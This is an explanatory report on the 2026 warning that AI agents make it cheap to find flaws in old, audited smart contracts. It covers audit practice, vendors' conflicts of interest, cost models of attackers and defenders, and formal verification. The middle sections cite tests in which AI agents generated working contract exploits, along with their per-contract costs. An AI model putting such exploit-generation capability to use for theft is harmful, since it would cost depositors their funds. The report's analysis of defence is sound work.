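# The 2026 warning that AI shortens the useful life of crypto security audits

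## The July 2026 warning and what an audit certifies

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds and moves assets by fixed rules. Before launching one, its developers usually pay outside specialists to check the code for flaws, which is called an audit. On 9 July 2026, the news site Cointelegraph reported a warning from blockchain security researchers that AI tools now help attackers find flaws in contracts that passed an audit years ago. The researchers said projects should have this old code audited again.

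The article drew on two companies. Ari Redbord spoke for TRM Labs, which traces stolen cryptocurrency and sells monitoring to exchanges. The other company, CertiK, sells audits and had published a half-year report on 6 July that also called for re-audits, which are new reviews of previously audited code, whether or not it has changed. The "researchers" are therefore staff of security and analytics firms, and the warning reached the public as journalism based on company statements, not as a study with a method that outsiders could repeat.

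In its press release on the half-year report, CertiK (2026) counted 204 incidents between January and June in which attackers exploited a flaw in code, with losses of $152 million. A growing share hit contracts more than a year old, which this report calls "old contracts." Incidents in that group rose from 7 in October 2025 to 18 in May 2026, and CertiK takes this as a sign that attackers are "systematically revisiting legacy codebases." That is a reasonable guess, but the count is weak evidence for it. Two months are too few to establish a trend, the number of old contracts keeps growing, and the count does not show which tools the attackers used. Neither the press release nor the summary that CertiK (2026) put on its own site mentions AI.

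It is also missing from TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026). The firm counted 207 hacks in the half-year, up from 83 a year earlier and the most it has recorded in any six months. Of these, 125 were attacks on smart contracts. TRM Labs attributed the rise to the growing number of protocols, tokens and contracts available to attack, and advised companies to keep paying for audits while giving more attention to the keys and approval systems that guard large transfers. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) does report TRM Labs as saying that the attackers behind two thefts in April, worth almost $600 million together, appear to have used AI to pick targets and design their attacks. But TRM Labs classes both thefts as compromises of infrastructure, so they are poor evidence about flaws in old contracts.

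Before Redbord and CertiK gave their warnings, Gabi Urrutia of the security firm Halborn told DL News that AI made "legacy-contract hunting cheaper, faster, and more scalable," above all for neglected deployments and old copies of other projects' code.

All of these firms have a commercial interest in the warning. Companies like CertiK are paid for re-audits, and OpenZeppelin, another audit firm, markets an AI review tool for recurring use, claiming that roughly one scan in three turns up a high- or critical-severity finding. The warning may still be right, since audit firms see more audited code than anyone else and would be among the first to notice if it had become easier to break. But it needs support from evidence that these firms did not produce.

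### Programs that hold money

Most of these contracts belong to decentralized finance, or DeFi. A DeFi protocol is a financial service, such as lending or trading, run by a set of smart contracts. In a lending protocol, a user sends tokens to a contract, which records the deposit and releases a loan without human review if the deposit is worth enough to cover it. In *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2026) put the assets that such contracts control at more than $123.6 billion.

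Smart contracts run without a clerk, which makes them both attractive and dangerous. A contract carries out any instruction its code permits, including ones its makers did not foresee. An exploit is the use of a flaw to take or misuse assets, and the blockchain processes it like any other valid transaction.

Anyone can inspect the target before an attack. Developers commonly post verified source code, meaning human-readable code that has been matched to the deployed program, on a blockchain explorer (a public website for looking up transactions and contracts). If they don't, the compiled program is still public, though much harder to read. CertiK's *How We Audit* points out that a DeFi project's transactions and stored data are also public. An attacker can therefore see what a contract does and how much money it holds without alerting anyone.

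Transfers take effect within seconds or minutes, and no bank stands behind them to reverse a fraudulent one. Victims do sometimes get money back, when an exchange freezes it or the thief returns it, but not often. By CertiK's figures, $115.3 million of the $1,315.7 million lost in the first half of 2026 was frozen or returned, a little under 9%. (That total includes phishing and stolen keys along with flaws in code.)

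Whether the makers can repair a flaw depends on how they built the contract. Nobody, including its makers, can change an immutable contract after deployment. This guarantees users that the rules will stay the same, but it also makes any mistakes in them permanent. The usual alternative is an upgradeable design, in which a fixed front contract passes users' requests to a second contract that holds the logic. Whoever controls the upgrade key can point the front contract at new logic. This allows repairs, but thieves could steal the key, and developers could introduce new flaws when they change the logic. Upgradeable designs have become more common, and auditors' findings have shifted with them. In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026), who works at the audit firm Oak Security, analyzed 23,818 published findings from 22 firms. Problems with upgrades and with the initial setup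 of contracts rose from about 4% of findings in 2022 to about 11% in 2025.

A smart contract also keeps running on the blockchain after its makers lose interest or move to a new version, unlike a web service, which a company can close by switching off the server. A contract that its makers no longer support is called deprecated. It may still hold users' funds with nobody watching it, and thefts from old contracts such as those of Aztec Connect and mySwap are part of the background to the warning.

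### How an audit works

An audit is a time-limited review of code by outside specialists, who report the flaws they find. The developers and reviewers first agree on which smart contracts the audit will cover and in which version. They can specify the version exactly because the developers' code repository records each saved version as a commit with its own identifier. The audit does not cover anything the developers write after that commit.

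The reviewers then load, compile and run the code. In the procedure CertiK describes, they next work out how the parts of the system fit together and list what could go wrong. For a voting system, they would ask who can make a proposal, what share of votes passes it, and which settings a privileged user can change. The answers become a checklist for the rest of the audit.

Static analysis tools make the first pass, scanning code without running it and flagging patterns that have caused trouble before. Auditors then check the results by hand and discard false alarms. Some firms add formal verification, a computer-checked mathematical proof that code meets a written specification.

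The tools are known to miss flaws in business logic, where every line of code may be sound but the financial rule it carries out is wrong. For example, a lending contract might miscalculate how much collateral a borrower must put up, an error a reader can spot only by knowing what the contract is for. Hu and colleagues distinguish these flaws from generic coding flaws, which tend to look alike from one project to the next. They cite an analysis of 127 real attacks in which existing tools could detect the flaw in only 25% of cases, covering 12% of the money lost.

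Human reviewers read the code line by line, which takes most of the time. They examine each function alone and then check how the functions interact, where CertiK says it has found many of the worst flaws. The second task has no clear end. A contract with 20 public functions allows 8,000 sequences of three calls (20 × 20 × 20), before anyone considers the amounts involved or the behavior of other contracts. Hu and colleagues say an audit usually takes one to two weeks. Reviewers can't check everything in that time, so they have to choose where to look, though good ones choose well.

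Auditors give each flaw a severity rating, and this report uses "serious bug" for anything they rate critical, high or medium. About 40% of the findings in Beyer's collection are serious bugs, and the rest are low-severity or informational remarks. The same rating can mean different things in different reports. Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson (2026), in *Do We Agree on What an "Audit" Is?*, examined 160 reports from 26 firms and found that only 26% defined their severity levels. Ratings can also be wrong. Auditors of the trading protocol Uranium Finance rated an arithmetic flaw as low, and in 2021 an attacker used it to take about $50 million.

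The client responds to the findings with corrected code or comments, the auditors update their assessment, and the exchange repeats. At CertiK this continues until the client is satisfied, which is an unusual stopping rule for an audit that the public treats as a certificate. Corrected code also has to be deployed to the blockchain. Uranium's developers had recognized their bug and written a fix, but the unfixed version was still live when the attacker struck.

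Finally, the firm publishes its report. No official standard governs its contents. Qasse and colleagues found a statement of scope in 90% of reports and the status of each finding in 72%, but proper version information in only 0.6% (a single report). The last figure probably overstates the problem, because the coders worked from section headings and the surrounding text and could have missed a commit identifier inside a table. Even so, readers will often have to work out for themselves whether the audited code is the code that now holds the money.

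### What the report does not promise

A clean audit report means that a particular team, using particular methods for a limited number of days, found no further flaws in one version of the code. The code may still have flaws that somebody else could find with more time or better tools.

A conventional audit also doesn't cover everything that can lose money. Beyer's list of what it leaves out includes how staff manage their keys, the systems that build and publish the software, the website through which users reach the contract, and code from outside suppliers. Key compromise, the theft or misuse of the secret keys or signing systems that control funds, can happen even when the contract has no flaws. In the largest cryptocurrency theft so far, at the exchange Bybit in February 2025, attackers tricked the people who approve transfers. Auditors had reviewed the underlying contract but not the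 interface those people used to give their approval.

Of the 218 exploited projects in Beyer's data, 105 (48%) had at least one public audit before the attack. This figure doesn't show that audits are ineffective, because it leaves out audited projects that were not exploited. If 90% of all projects had audits, compared with only 48% of the exploited ones, audits would appear very protective. Beyer also examined the twelve largest losses at audited projects. Nine had causes outside the usual scope of an audit. The other three involved a real contract flaw, but it was in code newer than the audit, in code excluded from the scope, or on a path that the reviewers had not fully traced.

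Careful projects combine audits with other checks. In *Higher Bug Bounties Won't Stop Hacks*, the security researcher samczsun describes the accepted routine as tests during development, audits and public review contests before launch, and then a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a flaw instead of exploiting it. The people who collect these rewards are white hats, researchers who look for flaws to report them or rescue funds. According to samczsun, this routine has removed so many flaws from deployed code that attackers have turned to stealing keys. Attackers still occasionally break into thoroughly audited protocols.

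### Three ways an audit goes stale

An audit report stays as accurate as it was when it was published. But it can become less useful for judging current risk if the code or its surroundings change, or if people get better at finding flaws.

A familiar problem with audits is that projects change their code afterward. Team Finance, a service that locks up tokens for other projects, lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function that its developers had added after the audit. CryptoPotato's *AI Coding Agents Have Made All DeFi Unsafe, Security Expert Says* reports OpenZeppelin's view that "code shipped between audits" was among the main causes of the $3.4 billion in thefts from crypto companies in 2025, along with stolen credentials and operational failures. The usual remedy is another audit. After an exploit of the Deus protocol, where the vulnerable contract had been outside the original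 scope, a writer in Cyber Defense Magazine urged projects to commission an audit every time they make a significant change.

**Changed surroundings** can harm a contract whose own code has stayed the same. Contracts rely on price feeds, tokens written by others, and the underlying blockchain. In December 2025 an upgrade to Ethereum, the largest blockchain for smart contracts, capped the computation that a single transaction may use. OpenZeppelin (2026) warned that this makes contracts more likely to run out of their computing allowance and fail. Auditors could have correctly approved a function in 2023 that now fails because it needs more computation than the cap allows.

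**Better search** can reveal a flaw that reviewers missed on the day of the audit, even if neither the code nor anything around it has changed. The audit firm zkSecurity reports that nearly every auditor now uses AI to understand code, detect flaws and demonstrate them. Dahlgren (2026), in *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, describes how the firm Trail of Bits prepared to review Miden, a new system for running programs with cryptographic proofs. For six months, its AI agents, language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code runner, built analysis software and a formal model of the system from scratch. The work produced 95 machine-checked proofs of correctness, and the new tools exposed a missing input check that could have let an attacker steal users' funds. Dahlgren says the firm could not have done this two years earlier. The case shows how far search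 has improved, but because Miden was new code, it doesn't show what the same effort would find in contracts that passed an audit in 2021. Closer to that question, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI agents had found two previously unknown flaws in tests on simulated blockchains.

To see how the three differ, suppose a small team deploys a savings contract in 2022. Auditors review it for two weeks but miss one flaw in the business logic. The team fixes every problem the auditors report. By 2026 the contract holds $400,000.

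If the team had added a withdrawal feature in 2023 without a review, the code would have changed. If the contract's price feed had switched to a different format in 2024, the surroundings would have changed, and the contract might have misread prices. Each event has a date, and an attentive team would notice it and know that the old audit no longer covers the contract. The standing advice to audit again after every significant change deals with the first case, and a modest extension of it deals with the second.

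Now suppose that neither event took place. The code of 2026 is the code of 2022, down to the last character, and everything it depends on behaves as before. What has changed is an attacker's arithmetic. Searching a contract is worth the trouble if

*p* × *V* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance that the search turns up a usable flaw, *V* is the money the attacker could take, and *C* is the cost of searching. Say that *p* is 2%. In 2022 a search of this depth takes a specialist 200 hours at $300 an hour, so *C* is $60,000. The expected gain is 2% of $400,000, or $8,000, and a rational thief moves on. The contract would have to hold more than $3 million to be worth a look. In 2026 an AI agent does a comparable search for $200. The same $8,000 now pays for it forty times over, and the smallest contract worth searching holds about $10,000.

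The team has done nothing wrong. It has shipped no new code, and no supplier has announced a change, so the rule "audit again after every significant change" never triggers a review of this contract.

This is the new part of the July warning. Search also improved before AI, as researchers published new kinds of flaw, which weakened earlier audits. But those advances came slowly, and using them still took a specialist hours per contract, which protected small and forgotten contracts. If that time has really fallen sharply, attacks should spread to contracts that were never worth the effort. TRM Labs put the loss from a typical hack in the first half of 2026 at about $219,000, which fits such a shift but fits equally well with TRM's own explanation that there are more contracts to attack.

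The arithmetic works for the defenders too. The team could run the same search for the same $200, before an attacker does.

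## The case for auditing old contracts again and again

One audit before launch does not protect a contract for life, according to Redbord, CertiK, Urrutia, Stephen Ajayi of the audit firm Hacken, and Meir Dolev of Cyvers, which sells live blockchain monitoring. Urrutia put it most bluntly in DL News' *Crypto hackers armed with AI stand to make millions of dollars*: "'Audited once' is no longer a serious security model." The argument for this view has five steps.

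1. Every audit leaves some flaws unfound.
2. Those flaws were fairly safe while searching for them was expensive.
3. AI makes searching cheap.
4. Attackers can therefore afford to search contracts that used to be too small or too obscure.
5. Defenders must therefore repeat the review as the tools improve.

### What audits leave behind

Audits miss flaws. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) gives the example of Thetanuts, which lost about $2.1 million through a faulty redemption calculation in an older vault. Nobody had reviewed the vault's logic since its original audit. The audit firm Zellic recalls that major firms constantly missed obvious bugs in 2021. Zellic competes with those firms, but some of today's old contracts had their only audit that year.

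*Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and three other academics, 2025) provides better evidence. It matched nearly 10,000 audit reports to thousands of DeFi protocols launched between January 2020 and January 2025, and to more than 300 security breaches. In the raw data, attackers hit audited protocols more often than unaudited ones, perhaps because riskier projects are more likely to buy audits. After several corrections for this, there was no reliable link between having any audit at all and suffering fewer breaches. Bug bounties and audits by top-tier firms were both associated with fewer breaches.

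This supports the claim that many audits leave a lot unfound. It also means that a second audit from a weak firm may add as little as the first. (The authors' top tier, which they define by visibility and market share, includes CertiK, Halborn and Hacken.)

An old audit keeps some value because the flaws that the first auditors found and the developers fixed are still fixed. The firm zkSecurity goes too far in *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* when it calls a three-year-old audit "almost worthless" in most cases, even if the code has not changed.

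### Whether expensive search was really the protection

The second step explains why attackers left old code alone, so it is partly judgement. The general theory is sound enough. According to *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025), criminals outside crypto make the same calculation, favoring attacks that work on many victims at once and skipping those that need tailoring.

zkSecurity describes a similar "accidental shelter" for advanced cryptography, where few attackers could read the code and simpler contracts often held more money. The shelter has worn thin. In 2026 came the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, programs that prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. White hats used one to rescue about $1.5 million, and the other cost its project 5 ether. Both systems had an improperly finished setup, which audits usually leave out of scope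 and which, zkSecurity says, a very simple AI prompt detects immediately.

For ordinary contracts, the history is harder to interpret. Landsman and colleagues found that nearly 80% of hacks came within six months of a protocol's launch. Attackers may have stopped searching older code because it was no longer profitable. Or they may have searched it, exploited the easy flaws, and left contracts that are sounder than average. In that case, attackers are less likely to find a usable flaw in an old contract than in a new one, and cheap search would earn them less than the argument suggests. The data also end in January 2025, before the tools that prompted the warning.

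The search for bugs was already partly automated before AI agents. *Auditor's Wishlist for Ethereum Security in 2026* (2026), by the audit firm ChainSecurity, attributes a meaningful fraction of the bugs disclosed and exploited in the past two years to fuzzing, in which software runs a program on many generated inputs to see what breaks. AI speeds up a fall in the cost of finding bugs that had already begun.

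### Cheap search and small targets

Anthropic has measured the fall in cost. In its October 2025 test on simulated blockchains, one pass over 2,849 contracts cost an average of $1.22 per contract. Because most contracts yielded nothing, finding each vulnerable one cost an average of $1,738, while the average exploit took in $1,847. The profit of $109 is small, but the median number of tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by about 70% across four generations of Claude models.

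These contracts were all less than about six months old, so the test shows what the search costs, but not how much it would find in old, audited code. Outside crypto, age has been poor protection for software. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites Anthropic's disclosure that its Claude Mythos Preview model found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, some in code dating back decades.

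The prediction that cheap search will lead to attacks on small contracts follows from the arithmetic if old contracts still contain flaws that the new tools can find. One incident in Anthropic's test fits this prediction. Four days after an agent found one of the two flaws, a real attacker independently used the same flaw to take about $1,000, which would pay a specialist for just over three hours at the $300 an hour assumed earlier. Nobody knows what tools the attacker used.

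Urrutia says AI only has to find old kinds of attack faster and at scale for the prediction to hold. In Hacken's report, Ajayi lists automated search for documented vulnerabilities as an established use of language models, and adds that the models have not yet been shown to produce a new class of attack. If attackers are mostly looking for known classes of flaw, defenders can look for them with the same cheap tools, and a small project may not need weeks of a specialist's time.

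### The threshold argument

Urrutia also argues that an attacker can profit from a find too small to justify the same search by a defender. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, make the same point with numbers. In their model both sides use the same AI tool, pay the same cost *c* for each scan, and are equally likely to find a flaw first. A fraction *ρ* of contracts contain an exploitable flaw, worth *V* to a thief. The expected payoffs from one scan are

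attacker: *ρV*/2 − *c*

defender: *ρbV*/2 − *c*

where *b* is the share of *V* that the defender receives as a bounty. The attacker breaks even when *V* = 2*c*/*ρ*, and the defender when *V* = 2*c*/(*bρ*). With a $3 scan, one exploitable contract in 1,000 and a 10% bounty, the attacker needs a flaw worth $6,000 and the defender needs one worth $60,000. Between those two values, theft pays and honest search does not.

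The gap also widens with each success, because a $100,000 theft pays for about 33,000 more scans, while the bounty on the same flaw pays for about 3,300.

But the "defender" in this model is an outsider working for a reward. A team that scans its own contract could save all of *V*, so *b* is 1 and its threshold is $6,000, the same as the attacker's. The asymmetry comes from the size of the bounty, so it applies where nobody with the full sum at stake is searching, as with many deprecated contracts. It also applies to a team that cares less about its users' deposits than about its own budget.

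Gervais and Zhou leave out the cost of human triage, and defenders also have to write and deploy a fix. AI reduces some of those costs too. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) lists reproducing a flaw, drafting a fix and preparing a report among the defensive tasks that language models make cheaper.

The same formula favors cheap scans over full re-audits for small old contracts, because the amount that must be at risk to justify a search rises in proportion to the search's cost. If a human review cost $30,000, an illustrative figure, and one contract in 1,000 were exploitable, the owner would break even only if the flaw put $60 million at risk. Even if human reviewers were so much better that they found a usable flaw in one contract in 100, the threshold would be $6 million.

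### Why once more is not enough

Even if every old contract needs a fresh review now, it does not follow that the reviews must continue. The best argument for repetition comes from *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026). In a Stackelberg model one side commits first and the other responds. Here the defender chooses how much to invest, and the attacker then decides how hard to search. The attacker gives up once

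*m* × *μ* ≥ *v* × *r* / *c*,

where *m* is the rate at which the defender discovers flaws, *μ* is the rate of repair, *v* is the value of a successful attack, *r* is the productivity of the attacker's search, and *c* is now the attacker's cost of effort.

If better tools double *r*, the right-hand side doubles, and the defender has to find flaws twice as fast, repair them twice as fast, or improve both by less. A defender who adopts the same tools may also double *m* and keep the balance, but one who relies on a 2022 audit falls behind. The model also implies that no amount of reviewing an old contract deters the attacker if nobody can repair the code or move the money, because *μ* is then close to zero.

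It also suggests that contracts should be reviewed again when the tools improve, because searching unchanged code with unchanged tools every year will find less and less. A yearly review is a convenient approximation, and how good it is depends on how fast the models improve.

### Re-audits, scans and monitoring

People who agree that one audit is not enough ask for quite different services.

In a **scheduled re-audit**, specialists review the code again. QuillAudits, another audit firm, recommends one after every major upgrade or significant change in a dependency, and at least once a year for live protocols even if the code hasn't changed. zkSecurity expects live protocols to need a re-audit "every X months" but doesn't specify X. It also suggests using a different team or method on the same code, which makes sense if the aim is to find what the first team missed.

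Ajayi predicts that continuous scanning of live systems by AI agents will become standard practice. Scanning is cheaper and more frequent than a re-audit, but shallower. zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditor, says the tool has missed bugs that the firm found later, and that critical code still needs expert review.

The word "continuous" can mislead buyers, because a service that reviews only changes will never examine an old contract that nobody edits. Zellic uses "continuous security" to mean an audit of every proposed code change. OpenZeppelin likewise describes its continuous program as running from the first saved version of the code through deployment and afterward, as systems evolve.

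**Live monitoring**, the business of Dolev's firm, watches transactions for signs of an attack and tries to stop the theft, rather than looking for flaws. QuillAudits says many exploits leave signals on the blockchain minutes before the largest losses. Those minutes help only if a person or an automatic mechanism can pause the contract. There may be no warning when the whole theft fits into one transaction, as it did in a June 2026 case in Hacken's report. The operator put that loss at $15 million, while independent checks put it at about $7.5 million.

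The firms also differ in emphasis. TRM Labs worries more about keys and approval systems than about code. Yellow (2025) reports that Hacken recommends auditing and disabling old contracts that keep special permissions, and that Hacken found more than 20% of the protocols exploited that year still had vulnerable legacy modules running.

Hacken's most useful observation is that old contracts drop out of audits, monitoring and bug bounties when a project moves to a new version. Later audits cover the new version, monitoring covers the new deployment, and the bug bounty lists the documented code, but the old contract sometimes still holds money. A team could therefore buy all three services and leave its oldest contract unprotected. Teams don't have to trust Hacken, which sells these services, because they can check the claim against their own contracts and scope documents in an afternoon.

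### The firms sell what they recommend

CertiK launched its own AI Auditor in April 2026, three months before the warning. The company said the tool identified 88.6% of vulnerability causes in a test on 35 incidents from 2026, as Lee reported in *CertiK Launches AI Audit Tool, Says It Detected 88.6% of Vulnerability Causes*. Halborn advertises repeat audits. QuillAudits advises yearly re-audits, then adds that more than 80% of its clients return.

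Other firms' diagnoses also tend to match what they sell. Immunefi, which runs bug bounty programs, partly credits bug bounties for a 74% fall in DeFi exploit losses since 2022, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). ChainSecurity is a partial exception, since its wishlist includes shared fuzzing infrastructure that white hats could use as a public good.

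The advice also predates the reason now given for it. In a funding pitch from around 2024, Cyvers argued that audits must not be the only line of defense and offered real-time detection as the answer. It cited past losses and claimed that auditors had reviewed more than 90% of the contracts exploited in 2023. (Beyer's figure, from a different sample, was 48%.) Cyvers gave this advice before AI agents could find exploits and would presumably give it regardless of what those agents could do, so its recommendation today is weak evidence that the danger has grown.

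None of this makes the argument wrong. A conflict of interest is a reason to discount a firm's judgement about how much to buy, to look for other sources on the facts, and to give more weight to statements that go against the firm's interest. Hacken would gain from alarm about AI, yet it reports that nobody has forensically tied any exploit in the second quarter of 2026 to AI tools. zkSecurity's admission about its own AI auditor also goes against its interest.

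Outsiders can check much of the rest. Landsman and colleagues sell no audits, and their results support the claim that audits miss a great deal. The evidence on the cost of searching for vulnerabilities comes from Anthropic, which sells the models but no audits, and from Gervais and Zhou, university researchers who also list a company affiliation. CERT-EU, a public body with nothing to sell, accepts that the economics have changed. CertiK's *Hack3D* (2026) interprets its own incident counts as a sign that attackers are returning to old code. Anyone with a list of incidents can redo those counts, because the blockchain records when each contract was deployed and when its money left.

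The benefit of re-auditing is much harder to check. Landsman and colleagues studied audits before launch and bounties after it, not second audits of unchanged code. A direct test would compare how often attackers succeeded against old contracts that were re-audited and against others of similar age, size and type that were not. The audit firms hold much of the data and would have good reason to publish it if the results were favorable.

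## Two views that repeated audits are not enough: withdraw the money, or prove the code correct

Re-audits are useful only if reviewers can find the remaining flaws before attackers do. Some people in the industry no longer believe reviewers can, and tell depositors to withdraw their money. Others want mathematical proof that the most important code follows its rules, so that its safety no longer depends on whether reviewers or attackers search harder.

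### The advice to withdraw

On 26 May 2026, Manuel Aráoz, co-founder of the audit firm OpenZeppelin, wrote on X, "I now consider all of DeFi unsafe." According to The Block's *OpenZeppelin founder says he now considers 'all of DeFi' unsafe* (2026), he had been advising friends and family to close every position, even in Aave, MakerDAO and Compound, which many investors regard as low-risk. He argued that AI agents are superhuman at finding vulnerabilities, and that a defender has to fix every flaw because an attacker needs only one.

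Gerrit Hall, who co-founded the security company Firepan and spent five years working on the exchange Curve Finance, gave similar advice in an interview quoted by DL News: "Everybody should stop using DeFi." He said attackers' capacity was improving far faster than defenders' tools.

Neither has an obvious interest in emptying DeFi. Firepan sells security to the kind of protocol that would lose its deposits, and Aráoz left OpenZeppelin in 2019. Some critics still called his post fear marketing for OpenZeppelin, as Gizmodo's *Crypto Security Pioneer* reports. The company distanced itself from the post and, according to The Defiant's *OpenZeppelin Pushes Back After Ex-CTO Declares All of DeFi Unsafe*, called the threat real but manageable. (OpenZeppelin depends on people continuing to use DeFi.)

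Other critics objected that less than a tenth of DeFi's recent problems came from code. Aráoz replied that he had meant security in a wider sense, including risk settings, economic design and daily operations, and that agents are superhuman at finding those weaknesses too. His original post contains no data for either version of the claim.

Withdrawing can be sensible even if most of DeFi is sound. David Christopher points out in Bankless' *Is DeFi's Security Model Broken?* that $11.8 billion sat in vaults on the lending protocol Morpho, earning 2–4% a year. Those depositors risk everything for a small return. If a vault pays a yearly yield *y*, a savings account pays *s*, and *q* is the yearly chance of losing the whole deposit, the vault does better on average only when

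(1 − *q*)(1 + *y*) > 1 + *s*.

With *y* at 3% and *s* at 2%, *q* has to stay below about 1%. Neither an audit nor a re-audit estimates *q*, so a cautious depositor may reasonably leave a protocol that is probably safe. Christopher calls the advice to exit everything alarmist, but was also staying out of DeFi.

Withdrawal also works when nobody can repair the contract. It lowers *V*, the money an attacker could take, in the earlier inequality *p* × *V* > *C*. But depositors have to remember that their money is there and then move it, which is hard to rely on with deprecated contracts. And if everyone withdrew their money, DeFi would cease to exist.

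### How far the asymmetry goes

The attacker's advantage is greatest when code has many flaws. Suppose a contract has *n* usable flaws and a review finds each one independently with probability *d*. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − *d*ⁿ. If *d* is 90%, that chance is 10% for a contract with one flaw and 65% for one with ten. The attacker doesn't need a reliable tool to find a surviving flaw. zkSecurity points out that if attempts are cheap enough, ten weak ones don't matter as long as the eleventh succeeds.

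The advantage shrinks if the code stays the same and the team fixes whatever each review finds. After *k* reviews, the chance that every flaw is gone is

(1 − (1 − *d*)ᵏ)ⁿ.

If a contract has ten flaws and *d* is 90%, the chance that every flaw has been found is 35% after one review, 90% after two and 99% after three. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has likewise argued that software in general has a finite number of defects and that defenders can now find them all.

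The formula is too favorable to defenders because it treats every review as independent of the last, while two runs of the same model will tend to miss the same flaws. This overlap also limits attackers, since a thief who runs a model the defender has already used will mostly find flaws that have been fixed. Defenders are in real trouble when their last review used much weaker tools than attackers have now, as is the case for most contracts audited in 2021 or 2022.

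New code can also undo the progress. StarkWare, the company behind the blockchain system Starknet, had paid for an audit of its proof software and had formally verified some of its components. In June 2026, a routine reorganization of the code introduced a flaw that would have let the software accept a proof of a false result. An AI tool caught the flaw soon afterward, as Sun (2026) describes in *Finding a vulnerability in Starknet's zero-knowledge proof system with our AI auditor*. No user lost money, since only an authorized party can generate proofs on Starknet. Sun first wrote that the flaw had been there all along and that the audit had missed it, but corrected the article after the auditors objected.

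A team can search a new contract for flaws with the best available model before the contract holds any money. An old contract already holds money, so each time a new model comes out, defenders and attackers race to find the flaws it can reveal.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide transaction details, fixed a serious flaw before any known attack. Taylor Hornby, a security researcher who works with the project, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to find the flaw, which would have let an attacker counterfeit unlimited tokens. According to Bloomberg's *Crypto Token's 50% Wipeout Shows Magnitude of AI-Hacking Threat*, the flaw was more than four years old, and Hornby found it one day after Anthropic released the model. Zcash's founder, Zooko Wilcox-O'Hearn, thought it unlikely that anyone had already used the flaw, though the network's secrecy makes this hard to confirm. The token still lost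 about half its value after the disclosure.

On 12 June, eight days after the disclosure, Wilcox-O'Hearn announced that Anthropic had checked Zcash with its Mythos model and found no further serious bugs in the protocol, according to Bitcoinist's *Zcash Founder Says Anthropic AI Audit Found No Serious Protocol Bugs*. This fits the idea that code eventually runs out of flaws to find, but it is only one case, and the announcement did not say which version of the code Anthropic had checked or how.

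Hayden Adams and Stani Kulechov, the founders of Uniswap and Aave, answered Aráoz by pointing out that defenders have the same AI tools as attackers. That is a good answer for Uniswap and Aave, which can pay people to use those tools. Zcash, too, had a researcher ready to try a new model the day it came out. But a deprecated contract usually has nobody checking it, so Aráoz's asymmetry applies almost fully.

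### Proving that code follows a rule

Eight days before Aráoz's post, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, published *A shallow dive into formal verification* (Buterin, 2026), an essay in favor of proving code correct. He accepts that AI's ability to find flaws is a severe problem, but expects it to be temporary. He wrote on X that he has "a much more optimistic take" than people who say secure code will become impossible (reproduced in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*). In his view, AI can write both a program and a proof that the program is correct. A computer checks the proof, and people need to read only the statement that it proves.

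A token contract makes a good small example. It keeps a list of balances and a separate figure for the total supply, and the two should always agree:

*T* = *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₘ

Here *T* is the total supply and each *b* is the balance of one of the *m* accounts. *You Can Formally Verify Your Smart Contract Today. Here's How* works through this rule for a simplified token with three operations:

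- A transfer of *x* tokens takes *x* from one balance and adds it to another, so neither side of the equation changes.
- Creating *x* tokens adds *x* to one balance and to *T*.
- Destroying *x* tokens subtracts *x* from one balance and from *T*.

The rule holds for a new token, whose figures are all zero, and none of the operations can break it. It therefore holds after any sequence of operations, however long. Testing can't establish this, because even trying every possible sequence of three calls would not show that the rule holds for every sequence of four.

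In the article's example, a Claude agent wrote the proof, about 60 lines long, and a program called Lean checked it. The article's author doesn't read most of these proofs, because Lean rejects any that contain a mistake. The rule itself is one line long and does need careful reading.

A failed proof can also expose a flaw. The author next modelled a vault, which takes deposits and issues its own tokens in return, and asked the agent to prove that no user's action could lower the value of a vault token. The agent gave up and supplied a counterexample in which the pricing formula went wrong when a vault had emptied and then took new deposits. This weakness is related to a known class of flaw, the donation attack. With a standard fix in place, the agent completed the proof in about 150 lines.

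Buterin thinks proof works best where the goal is much simpler than the code that achieves it. Most of his examples are parts of Ethereum itself, such as new signature schemes and the software that executes contracts. He expects software to divide into a small, secure core and less trustworthy edges that run with few permissions. Christopher, in *Crypto's Formal Verification Moment*, would include bridges, wallets and token accounting in the core. This approach is mainly for code that developers haven't written yet, and it leaves open what to do about contracts already running.

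### Proofs for code that already exists

The token proof concerns a model of a contract, but the program on the blockchain could behave differently. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Foundational Refinement Proofs for EVM Bytecode, at the Price of Tokens*, show how to close that gap. AI agents wrote a readable description of each contract's behavior, then proved in Lean that the compiled program matches the description. They succeeded with 35 real, unaltered contracts, including core contracts of Safe, Morpho, Compound and Uniswap.

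The researchers kept detailed records for nine of the contracts. Writing and checking the description took one to five hours per contract, and the proof took another six to 35 hours. For four of the nine, the agents completed the proof from the initial prompt alone, and the other five needed a few human inputs.

This method suits old contracts too. The 35 include code written for a compiler version from early 2020, and a contract that never changes needs only one proof. When code does change, agents can often reuse the earlier work. In one case they repaired a proof in under two hours, compared with 18 hours for the original.

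A program proven to match its description can still be unsafe. If a contract miscalculates interest, an accurate description contains the same miscalculation, and the proof still succeeds. Somebody also has to state what the contract must never do and prove that the description rules it out. Lazaropoulos and Paraskevopoulou did this for a token by proving a rule about balances and supply from the description, then using the match between the description and the compiled program to show that the program obeys the rule too.

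Even the first step helps auditors, because they can review a readable description knowing that the program behaves as described. It also protects against mistakes by the compiler, the software that translates source code into the program that runs. In two cases, writing the description revealed a known compiler bug.

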